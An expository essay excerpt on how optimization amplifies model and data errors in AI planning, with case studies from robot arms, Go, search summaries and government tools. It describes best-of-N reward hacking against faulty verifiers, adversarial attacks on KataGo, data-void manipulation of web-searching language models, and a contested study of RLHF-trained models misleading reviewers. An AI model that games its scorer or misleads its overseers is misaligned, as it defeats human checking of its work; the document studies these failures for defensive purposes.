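Gui and colleagues show that if quality is bounded and the errors don't depend on it, the result depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, the chosen plan keeps getting better as N grows and approaches the best possible quality. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the quality of a random draft. If the scoring program is least accurate about the worst plans, even normal errors can make the chosen plan worse than a random draft. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful.

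Harmful cases were a minority when Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth by score were better than average. The six exceptions all involved writing programs. Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing between two answers, and its choices were correct 5.9 percentage points less often when it had 32. Three other reward models made results worse from the second answer onward and ended 7.6 to 17.1 points down.

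At this scale, then, the decline is an exception and occurs mostly in one domain. But sampling 32 answers reveals little about rarer errors, because a flaw confined to the top thousandth of scores has hardly any effect until the search covers hundreds of answers. A curve that is still rising at 32 answers may therefore not keep rising to 1,000.

### Robot arms and a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately put errors into a simulator to compare its predictions with the correct ones. A trained model controlling a simulated robot arm proposed N short sequences of movements. A second program, the *verifier*, simulated each sequence for five steps and scored it, giving equal weight to task progress and safety, with deductions for violations such as touching a person's hand. The arm carried out the highest-scoring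 sequence, and the process repeated.

They ran 60 tasks ten times each, with a perfect verifier and with three faulty ones. One misjudged the positions of objects, with random errors that were typically 10 centimeters along each axis. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

| Selection | Completed safely | Any violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
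| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, average of the three faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Overall, a wide search with a faulty verifier was no worse than no search and probably somewhat better, though the 3-point gain could be chance. It achieved about half of the possible improvement in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

Results on some tasks got worse as the search widened. When the arm had to hand over a soda can and the verifier misjudged positions, safe completions fell from five runs in ten at N = 5 to one in ten at N = 75. In the hardest tasks with a person nearby, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completions fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, so they show that a decline can happen but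 not how often. A rerun of the tasks with a person nearby gave a similar drop, from 77% to 64%.

An arm can choose an unsafe movement for two reasons. The verifier may predict the violation but give the movement so many points for progress that it wins anyway. This is a fault in the objective, and it can occur even with a perfect verifier. Or the verifier may miss the violation. To isolate missed violations, Khattar and colleagues went through saved decisions from 40 of the tasks, using the verifier that misjudged positions. They discarded every sequence for which it predicted a violation and took the one with the most progress from the rest. This rule chose an unsafe sequence at 95 decisions with five candidates and at 161 decisions with 75 candidates.

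Part of that increase may have come from the rule choosing more often. With five candidates, it found none acceptable at 268 decisions and chose nothing, whereas with 75 it always found one. However, missed violations also increased with N in separate runs with the other two verifiers, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

### Why a filter misses what the model misses

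To protect the arm, Khattar and colleagues applied a filter that rejected every sequence in which the verifier predicted a violation. The unsafe sequences that remained were those that looked safe in the simulation, and no further rule of this kind could remove them. If two sequences have identical predictions, a filter that uses only those predictions must accept both or reject both, even if one would hit somebody's hand.

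A wider search makes this worse when the unsafe sequences also score well. Suppose one sequence in a hundred would hit the hand but looks safe, and reaching past the hand is the quickest route to the goal. The filter passes such a sequence, and its progress score ranks it first. A search over 5 candidates includes at least one such sequence about 5% of the time, and a search over 75 does about 53% of the time.

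A safety margin would help somewhat. If the filter rejected every path predicted to come within 20 centimeters of a hand, it would catch many unsafe paths that it would otherwise miss because of 10-centimeter position errors, but it would also reject many harmless ones. Setting the margin requires knowing roughly how wrong the simulation is, which means comparing it with real positions. A check can catch the model's mistakes if it uses information that the model lacks or got wrong, such as readings from a contact sensor or predictions from a second simulator with different faults.

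### The attacks on KataGo

An opponent can search for a model's errors, while a random draft hits them by accident. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the Go program that adds a small reward for points to its reward for winning. Each attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network while planning its own moves. The attackers never became good at Go, and human amateurs beat them.

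The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against this protected version. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

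For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the stones. AlphaGo's estimate was also slow to fall in game 4 against Lee Sedol, but it started from only about 70%.

With more search, KataGo lost less often to the attacker, but it still lost most games. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet the attacker beat the unprotected version in 97% of games at that setting. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Searching further ahead gives it a better chance of finding the capture in time, but it uses the same faulty network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

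From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where such an attack was under way. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, even without search. Researchers then trained the attackers further against the new networks. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the number of positions KataGo examined per move in parentheses.

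| KataGo network | Attacker | Moderate search | Deeper search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Original | 97% (4,096) | 72% (10 million) |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 47% (4,096) | 17.5% (100,000) |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024 | Retrained | | 56% (65,536) |

*Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the figures for December 2023, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives those for May 2024. These figures do not show that KataGo was getting weaker, because the attackers were trained differently. Every retrained network was still vulnerable to some version of the ring attack. At 512 positions per move, the December 2023 network also lost 91% of games to an attacker that got it to give away two stones for no reason.

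Tseng and colleagues tried two stronger defenses. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. That attacker won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions, but the ninth-round attacker still won 42% when it examined 65,536. The other defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old type caused the weakness. The new program, examining 65,536 positions per move, lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

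The different ring attacks look much alike to a human player, and a beginner can easily learn to defend against them. The networks seem to have learned something narrower from their training examples, so each correction still left them vulnerable to similar attacks, much as Dantzig's limit on bran still allowed too much molasses.

These results are less alarming for a program that has no opponent. Training the ring attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness in earlier years of public use. In an ordinary game, KataGo's 99% estimate of its chance of winning is probably close to the truth. A planner's optimizer resembles the attacker only in searching for whatever the model rates highly, including plans that the model overrates. It doesn't search for plans that will fail. But the attacks show that a model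 can be far better than people on average and still be wrong by almost 100 percentage points about positions that a beginner would judge correctly.

### Penalizing uncertain scores

If a model is least reliable about unusual plans, a program can lower the scores of those plans. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, that wrote up to 512 answers to each question. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Since the network had practiced only on those, it made larger errors on unusual ones. With r as the reward model's score, α as the size of the second network's error and λ as a weight, the program picked the answer with the highest

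r − λα

| Test | Score only, best N | Score only, N = 512 | Score and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the penalty prevented nearly all of the decline and gave better answers than the score alone did at any N. On the two harder tests, the program did best when it picked the most typical answer without using the score, so at large N the reward model evidently made its choices worse.

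It is less clear what the penalty detects. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line above a short, correct one in the expected format, while the penalty favored the short one. Part of the gain may therefore come from formatting. The penalty also lowers the scores of good answers of an unfamiliar kind, and it can't detect the reward model's errors on typical answers.

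### Soft selection and earlier stopping

Another option is to rely less on the single highest score. In *soft selection*, a program picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(β · scoreᵢ). At β = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and at very high β the program almost always picks the top one. In between, even if an overrated candidate has the highest score, the program sometimes picks other good candidates instead.

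Khalaf and colleagues tested it on a scoring program that they had made wrong about the top 5% of answers. From about 50 candidates onward, a well-chosen β gave an average quality about 10% higher than always taking the top score. On the robot tasks, with 75 candidates, the best settings that Khattar and colleagues tried had the following effects:

| Verifier's fault | Completed safely, top score → soft | Any violation, top score → soft |
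| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Misjudged positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

These gains are probably a little too high, because Khattar and colleagues compared four values of β on the same tasks they used to measure the gains. The best value also differed between faults, so a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the verifier can't be sure of choosing a good one.

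They also tried reweighting safety and progress by how reliable each prediction was. This reduced violations slightly when the arm responded too strongly and increased them when it responded too weakly. For the verifier that misjudged positions, the procedure set the weight of safety to zero, apparently because the verifier's safety predictions were too poor to be useful, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

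Writing fewer drafts can work as well as soft selection. Gui and colleagues used half of their questions to find the best number of drafts for each reward model and tested that limit on the other half. In the six combinations where top-scoring programs were worse than average, the limit and soft selection each raised correctness by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 drafts. Over all 65 combinations, the gains were below one point. Both methods require someone to know the right answers to a sample of questions, which is easy for programs with tests but hard for plans that take a year to carry out.

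### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer*, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, is designed to stay close to ordinary plans. It starts from a *base distribution* of plans, such as those that people in the field have made, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, including how to handle ties.

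In the earlier example with 1% flawed drafts, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks a flawed draft one time in ten and otherwise a draft with an average quality of 95. Its overall average is 86, compared with 82 for best-of-N with the best choice of N. With q = 1%, it would pick only flawed drafts. So q has to be well above the share of plans that the model badly overrates, and that share is usually unknown. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) poses the open question of when a system could adjust such a threshold by itself.

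The main attraction of a quantilizer is a guarantee that holds however wrong the scores are. Choosing at random from the top fraction q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one ordinary plan in 100,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks a disastrous plan at most once in 1,000 times. Best-of-N selection has a similar limit, since choosing among N drafts makes any plan at most N times as likely. A planner that writes ten drafts is therefore much safer in this respect than a program like Dantzig's, which searches every possible plan and always recommends the one with the highest score, even if it is disastrous.

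The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If a language model writes the ordinary plans and one in ten is dangerous, the top 10% could all be dangerous, so choosing from them guarantees nothing. Drawing only from menus people eat would have kept a quantilizer from offering Dantzig 500 gallons of vinegar, but also from offering him a good menu that nobody had tried.

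## What unchecked inputs do to a plan

A program with a perfect model can still recommend an absurd plan if its data are wrong, and one wrong entry affects the plan far more than it affects an average. Suppose a table lists 500 items that all score about 1, and someone records one of them as 10. The average rises by less than 2%, so a report based on it would hardly change, but an optimizer would recommend the wrongly recorded item because it has the highest score.

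Much smaller errors can have the same effect. If the true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of the 500 items scores about 1.3. An average item then needs an error of only 0.3 to reach the top, which moves the average of the table by 0.06%. Recording a score too low does less damage. It changes the recommendation only if that item was the best one, and the runner-up is typically just 0.03 worse. For a program that minimizes cost, the dangerous error is a price that is too low, such as one left at zero.

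More data make a wrong recommendation more likely, even though they make an average more reliable. Extra drafts likewise make a flawed pick more likely in best-of-N selection. If one entry in a thousand contains an error that lifts its item above all the correct ones, a table of 5,000 items will almost certainly have a mistake at the top, even though 99.9% of its entries are correct.

Errors in constraints cause trouble because an optimizer tends to go right up to the limit. If a table lists a 10-ton truck as a 12-ton truck, a program that loads trucks as fully as possible will overload it by two tons. A dispatcher who usually loads eight tons would never discover the error.

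### A recipe with bleach

Sometimes the faulty input is the user's request. In 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched an online meal planner to help customers use up leftovers. Customers entered at least three ingredients, and a tool based on ChatGPT wrote a recipe, according to Pekic's *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste*. Customers soon entered household products that were not food. The planner returned recipes for chlorine gas, "poison bread sandwiches" and "bleach-infused rice surprise", all with cheery commentary, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create deadly chlorine*.

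The designers had apparently assumed that people would enter only food, much as Dantzig's doctor assumed that nobody would eat too much salt. No good recipe combines rice and bleach, so the program should have refused, but a program that always returns its best attempt cannot refuse. Search may have played no part here, because a fault in the request will probably appear in the first draft too.

These customers were testing the planner, and nobody was likely to eat the results. But another customer might enter rhubarb leaves without knowing they are poisonous. A list of permitted ingredients would block both the leaves and the bleach, but it would also reject some unusual foods. It would still allow unappealing but safe recipes, such as the planner's "oreo vegetable stir-fry".

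### A joke about eating rocks

A program that searches the web finds its own inputs, so the user may never see a bad one. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews across the United States. A language model writes these summaries from web pages, and they appear above the ordinary search results. Fortune (2024) quoted one that advised users to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" of a pizza. Google complained that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, but Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed that Overviews recommended eating one to three rocks a day, and traced the idea to the satirical newspaper The Onion.

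Google's account of the episode, *AI Overviews*, attributes the rock advice to a *data void*, a topic with little good material. Almost nobody had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious pages discuss the question. A geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and the Overview linked to that page. The glue advice came from forum posts, which Google describes as sarcastic or "troll-y".

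Search engines make this kind of mistake likely because they favor pages that closely match the question. A joke about an ordinary question competes with thousands of serious pages, but few serious authors write about how many rocks to eat, so the page that best matches that question is probably a joke, a mistake or a trap.

Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited satire and forum posts as sources, and stopped showing Overviews for some types of questions where they had been unhelpful. It also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million queries with an Overview, but that figure covers harmful or obscene content, not every false answer.

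Later measurements suggest that the Overviews have become more accurate but harder to verify. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches on factual questions for the New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second, according to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objects that the test questions contain errors and don't resemble real searches. Oumi also checked the answers with an AI model, which can make mistakes.

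*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used 55,393 trending searches instead and split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the page text that the researchers could retrieve. The cited sites were more credible on average than the other first-page results, but a site's credibility had little to do with whether the claims matched it. Better sources alone would therefore not remove these errors.

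Anyone can also fill a data void on purpose. In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes on a page for his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact within 24 hours, he writes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Almost nobody searches for the topic, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, so his page had little competition. Such pages take little effort to make. For the experiments in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), ChatGPT wrote one for each of 56 invented claims, including the claim that small aircraft are always red. The page for that claim had an author, a date and a location, and repeated its statistics in a summary.

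The hot dog ranking was harmless, but the BBC found people using the same method to influence answers about health supplements and retirement finances, according to *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, Dnes.bg's Bulgarian report on the investigation. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Google calls this a clarification of existing policy, and Dnes.bg reports that the trick was still in use afterward. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why Google will find it difficult to stop manipulation at the source. In June, Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that a German court had held the company liable for false Overviews, which also gives it a legal reason to try to stop the manipulation.

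### A thousand contracts at $34 million

A system can also produce a wrong value even when the right one is easy to look up. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. A language model extracted details such as each contract's value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for cancelable. He gave the department's staff a list with the munchable contracts at the top.

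ProPublica, which obtained the code and the flagged contracts, found that the model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the tool had used an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were available in USASpending, a public database, as ProPublica explains in its analysis of the tool's instructions.

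A program that ranked contracts by possible savings would have put many of those 1,100 near the top. Lavingia's tool flagged contracts mainly because the work was not "direct patient care". It cited that reason in nearly every justification, so the inflated values may have changed few of the flags. Lavingia says that staff later corrected the values and that people reviewed every contract before canceling it.

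Missing information had a clearer effect. The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, which often left out details the model needed. One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The model answered "not found" in every field, assumed that the work was administrative, and flagged the contract. Like the zero for water in Dantzig's vinegar entry, the assumption went into the calculation as if it were a fact. A safer tool would have set the contract aside until someone supplied the missing details.

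It is still unclear how much damage the tool did. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. The tool may not have caused those cancellations. Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655 canceled contracts in total, and ProPublica reports that the department's own lists were incomplete and had significant errors. ProPublica also reports that two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

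### Polls that were wrong in the same direction

If several sources are wrong in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the error. Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign relied on a program called Ada to simulate the election and help decide where to spend money. Its inputs presumably included polls, but Roff, Winterton and Bliss point out that outsiders know little about its data or design. They conjecture that it relied on faulty assumptions about voters. They also note that only a few top advisers had access to Ada, so hardly anyone could criticize its output.

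*How Trump beat Ada's big data*, a critic's 2018 essay published by Oxford University Press, claims that the Clinton campaign's program, Ada, controlled nearly all spending on television ads, which made up 70% of the budget. According to the essay, the program led the campaign to take blue-collar voters for granted and to send Clinton to Arizona while she almost ignored Michigan and Wisconsin. Public polls showed her ahead in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, but she lost each by less than one percentage point. One likely reason for the polling error is that many state polls included too many college graduates, who favored Clinton, and did not correct for it.

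Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points in each of three states, and the polling error in each has a standard deviation of 3 points. She has a 16% chance of losing each state. Her chance of losing all three is about 0.4% if the errors are independent, but 16% if they are identical.

An error shared by all the polls can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose, with the same standard deviation, that polls put Clinton 6 points ahead in Wisconsin and 3 points behind in Arizona. Gaining one more point raises her chance of winning by 1.3 percentage points in Wisconsin and 9.4 in Arizona. Wisconsin had 10 electoral votes and Arizona had 11, so a program would spend the money in Arizona. If the race in Wisconsin is really tied, an extra point there raises her chance by 13 percentage points, ten times the program's figure. Even if the polls overrate her equally in both states, an error of just over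 2 points is enough to make Wisconsin the better choice. These figures are invented because Ada's are not public.

Better choices probably would not have changed the result. Clinton won states with 232 electoral votes and needed 270. Michigan and Wisconsin together had 26, so winning both would have brought her to 258. She would still have needed another large state such as Pennsylvania or Florida, both of which she lost despite campaigning hard there. The evidence that Ada caused her loss is therefore weak, even if its polls were wrong.

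### Two Air Force experiments

The US Air Force compared software with human planners in two experiments in 2025. In one of them, DASH-2, the software matched targets with aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

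Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that some called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Clouds can block infrared light, so a program that ignores the weather in effect plans for a clear sky. Claude blamed the schedule, which gave the developers only two weeks to build their tools and no time for every check.

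The service's own report, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable and describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with that of people. The two accounts are compatible if the human planners also made mistakes. Henley adds that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. More than two-thirds of that algorithm's invalid recommendations therefore had one cause, which she does not identify.

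The software did much better in DASH-3, held later that year. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

Both sides received about 20 pages of material, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. The company behind the best tool "had normalized all the data", the experiment's leader, Colonel John Ohlund, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. It had also adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form that its program could use. Normalizing data means putting it into a consistent format, with the same units and names throughout. An optimizer that reads a missile's range of 300 kilometers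 as 300 nautical miles will almost double the missile's actual range, and is likely to choose it for distant targets.

The 70% and 97% shares of valid plans come from different tasks, and the Air Force did not report running the best tool on the original spreadsheets, so the experiments don't show that clean data caused the increase. DASH-3 included unfamiliar problems such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, while most of the human planners had trained for air operations. They worked under deliberate time pressure and with unclassified approximations of their usual data. Ohlund said that they often forgot or misremembered the new material.

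The 97% figure also comes from the best of several tools, so the optimizer's curse applies to it. DASH-3 did not test whether developers had fixed the weather problem, either. The simulation did not fully include weather, and staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. All the figures come from the Air Force, which had an interest in the project's success. However, Ohlund volunteered many of these caveats and said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

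### What each check can miss

A *range check* rejects values outside plausible limits, and a *unit check* confirms that every value in a column uses the same unit. In the table of 500 items, a maximum score of 2 would catch the false 10 but miss the error of 0.3, which is also large enough to change the recommendation. Lowering the maximum to 1.25 would catch that error too, but it would also reject the best items, which the program is supposed to find.

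Values that are plausible individually can also be absurd together. A hospital system may well have a contract worth $34 million, so a range check could have passed all 1,100 of those values. Counting how often each value occurred would have exposed the problem. People who know the field can apply similar checks to a finished plan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major General Luke Cropsey recommended narrow uses of AI because officers then still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like.

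*Provenance* is a record of where each value came from, including the document, its version and the passage. It would have helped reviewers find the outdated contracts at Veterans Affairs and trace the advice about rocks to The Onion. But a good source does not guarantee a correct value. The Decoder reports that when someone asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an AI Overview found the right website, which listed him as a member, but still claimed there was no record of his induction. A link to the page lets someone compare the value with the passage, but someone still has to do it.

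Checking a value against a second source catches errors that the sources don't share. A comparison with USASpending would have corrected the contract values. But the rock advice appeared both in The Onion and on the geological software company's website, so a program that counted matching pages would have found two. *GEO-Flag* (2026) describes a deliberate version, in which someone publishes a false claim on one site and cites it from another. Two polls that overrepresent college graduates to the same degree also agree, without any copying. The second source should therefore use a different method. The campaign could have checked Ada's polls against an actual vote, the Michigan primary, which Clinton had unexpectedly lost to Bernie Sanders.

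Another check is to change the inputs slightly, rerun the program, and see whether the plan changes. This works well for small random errors, like the noisy object positions that misled the robot arm. If the recommended plan changes whenever an input is changed by the size of its likely error, the data are not precise enough to show which plan is best. That may not matter much, because the leading plans could be almost equally good.

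But a very large error can make a plan look stable. In the table of 500 items, changing every score by 10% leaves the false score of 10 far ahead of the rest. Removing the top item and running the program again is more useful. The best score then falls from 10 to 1.3, which is a good reason to check the removed item. This test does not help if many items share the same error, as the 1,100 contracts did. In that case, all the affected inputs have to be changed together, for instance by lowering Clinton's lead in every state by 3 points.

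A plan that stays the same can also reveal a fault. If the weather changes from clear to cloudy and the program still recommends infrared-guided weapons, it is probably ignoring the weather. With language models, a changed answer is harder to interpret. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports inconsistent answers to searches with the same intent, and The Decoder notes that even identical searches seconds apart can produce different Overviews. A tester should first repeat the same request several times to see how much the answer varies without any change in input.

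Checking every entry is often impractical, but an operator can start with the data behind the recommended plan. Suppose 5 of 5,000 entries contain errors that lift their items above all the correct ones. An operator who repeatedly checks the top item, corrects any error and reruns the program will reach a correct item on the sixth check. Dantzig did essentially this with his menus. The method misses good items whose values in the table are too low, and it requires a true value to check against. The public database provided one for a contract's price, but nobody had one for the Wisconsin vote before the election.

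## Why a bad plan reads well and gets past its operators

Rechecking the data behind a recommended plan helps only if someone suspects the plan. Operators often have little reason to suspect it, because nearly everything in it is fine.

A five-day itinerary might have 20 parts, such as flights, hotels, meals and tickets. One part may have a wrong quantity, like a $90 taxi fare listed as $9, or leave out a condition, like a ferry that runs only in summer. Or the parts may be good separately but not together, as when a flight lands at 1 a.m. and a boat trip leaves at 6 a.m. the same day. If only one part is bad, a reviewer who checks five at random finds it a quarter of the time. Checking parts one by one never finds a bad combination, and checking every pair would mean 190 comparisons.

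Each step also follows from the one before. If the planner's data list the ferry as running all year, the planner books a hotel on the island and then a restaurant near the hotel. Both choices make sense if the ferry runs, so the plan's coherence is not evidence that it does.

Constraints make the remaining faults harder to spot. They remove plans with faults the designers thought of, and a reviewer will mostly think of the same ones. The remaining faults are more likely to resemble the choice of infrared-guided weapons in the Air Force's DASH-2 plans, which was bad only because of clouds.

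Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how often people catch different kinds of error. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value described as correct "according to the AI", which the worker had to accept or reject. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and modeled the errors on those that language models make.

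| Error in the suggested value | Caught |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that breaks a rule about what counts | 31% |

A worker could catch the first two kinds of fault by comparing the value with the table. Catching the third required understanding the rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. With only ten tables, one hard case may account for much of the 31%. But absurd plans often have the third kind of fault. Dantzig's plan for 200 bouillon cubes agreed with his food tables, and a reviewer had to know something about salt to object.

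### A fluent reason for any plan

A language model can write a good recommendation for a plan that an optimizer picked only for its score. Dantzig's first menu included vinegar because of a data error, but a language model could have justified it with the true claims that vinegar has very few calories and keeps for years.

A justification is evidence for a plan only to the extent that bad plans are harder to justify. Suppose 10% of plans are bad, and a language model can write a convincing case for 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. After reading a convincing case, the operator should lower their estimate of the chance that the plan is bad from 10% to 9.5%. If the plan instead passed a test that 95% of good plans and 10% of bad plans pass, the estimate should fall to 1.2%.

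Training may widen the gap between how convincing an answer is and how correct it is. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model predicts people will like. Human approval is then a proxy for quality, and Goodhart's law applies to it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and they saw the model's argument for it. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but reviewers approved far more of the wrong answers. The approval rate rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70%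 in two versions of the question task, and from 30% to 48% for wrong programs.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. After training, the invented evidence in the models' arguments for wrong answers was more convincing, and the arguments contradicted themselves less and had subtler errors about cause and effect. The wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. The students usually wrote simple tests, and training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

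These numbers are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original study therefore shows what convincing wrong answers can look like, but not that ordinary training makes them more common.

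*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that does not depend on RLHF. The study tested a program that answers questions about skin diseases and cites medical sources. Forty-six physicians made 736 decisions. For each, they first answered alone, then saw the program's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the program.

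Much depended on the citations:

| Situation | No source seemed to support the program | At least one did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, program right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, program wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians had good reason to rely on the sources. The program's answer was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question thought at least one source supported it, compared with 66% otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up.

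This is a correlation from a small number of cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. They told the physicians to rate the sources separately from the answer, but a physician who already found the answer plausible may still have rated its sources more generously.

Other kinds of explanation have not reliably protected people either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce people's reliance on wrong advice and sometimes increase their trust in it. It also reports that people defer to a program more when its output is harder to verify. An explanation is therefore more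 useful if it gives the operator something easy to check. For the Dantzigs, "the table lists vinegar as containing no water" would have done this.

### Cadets and aircraft

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operator makes an error of *commission* by approving a menu with 500 gallons of vinegar, and an error of *omission* by failing to notice, because the program gave no warning, that the requirements have no limit on salt. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's correct advice.

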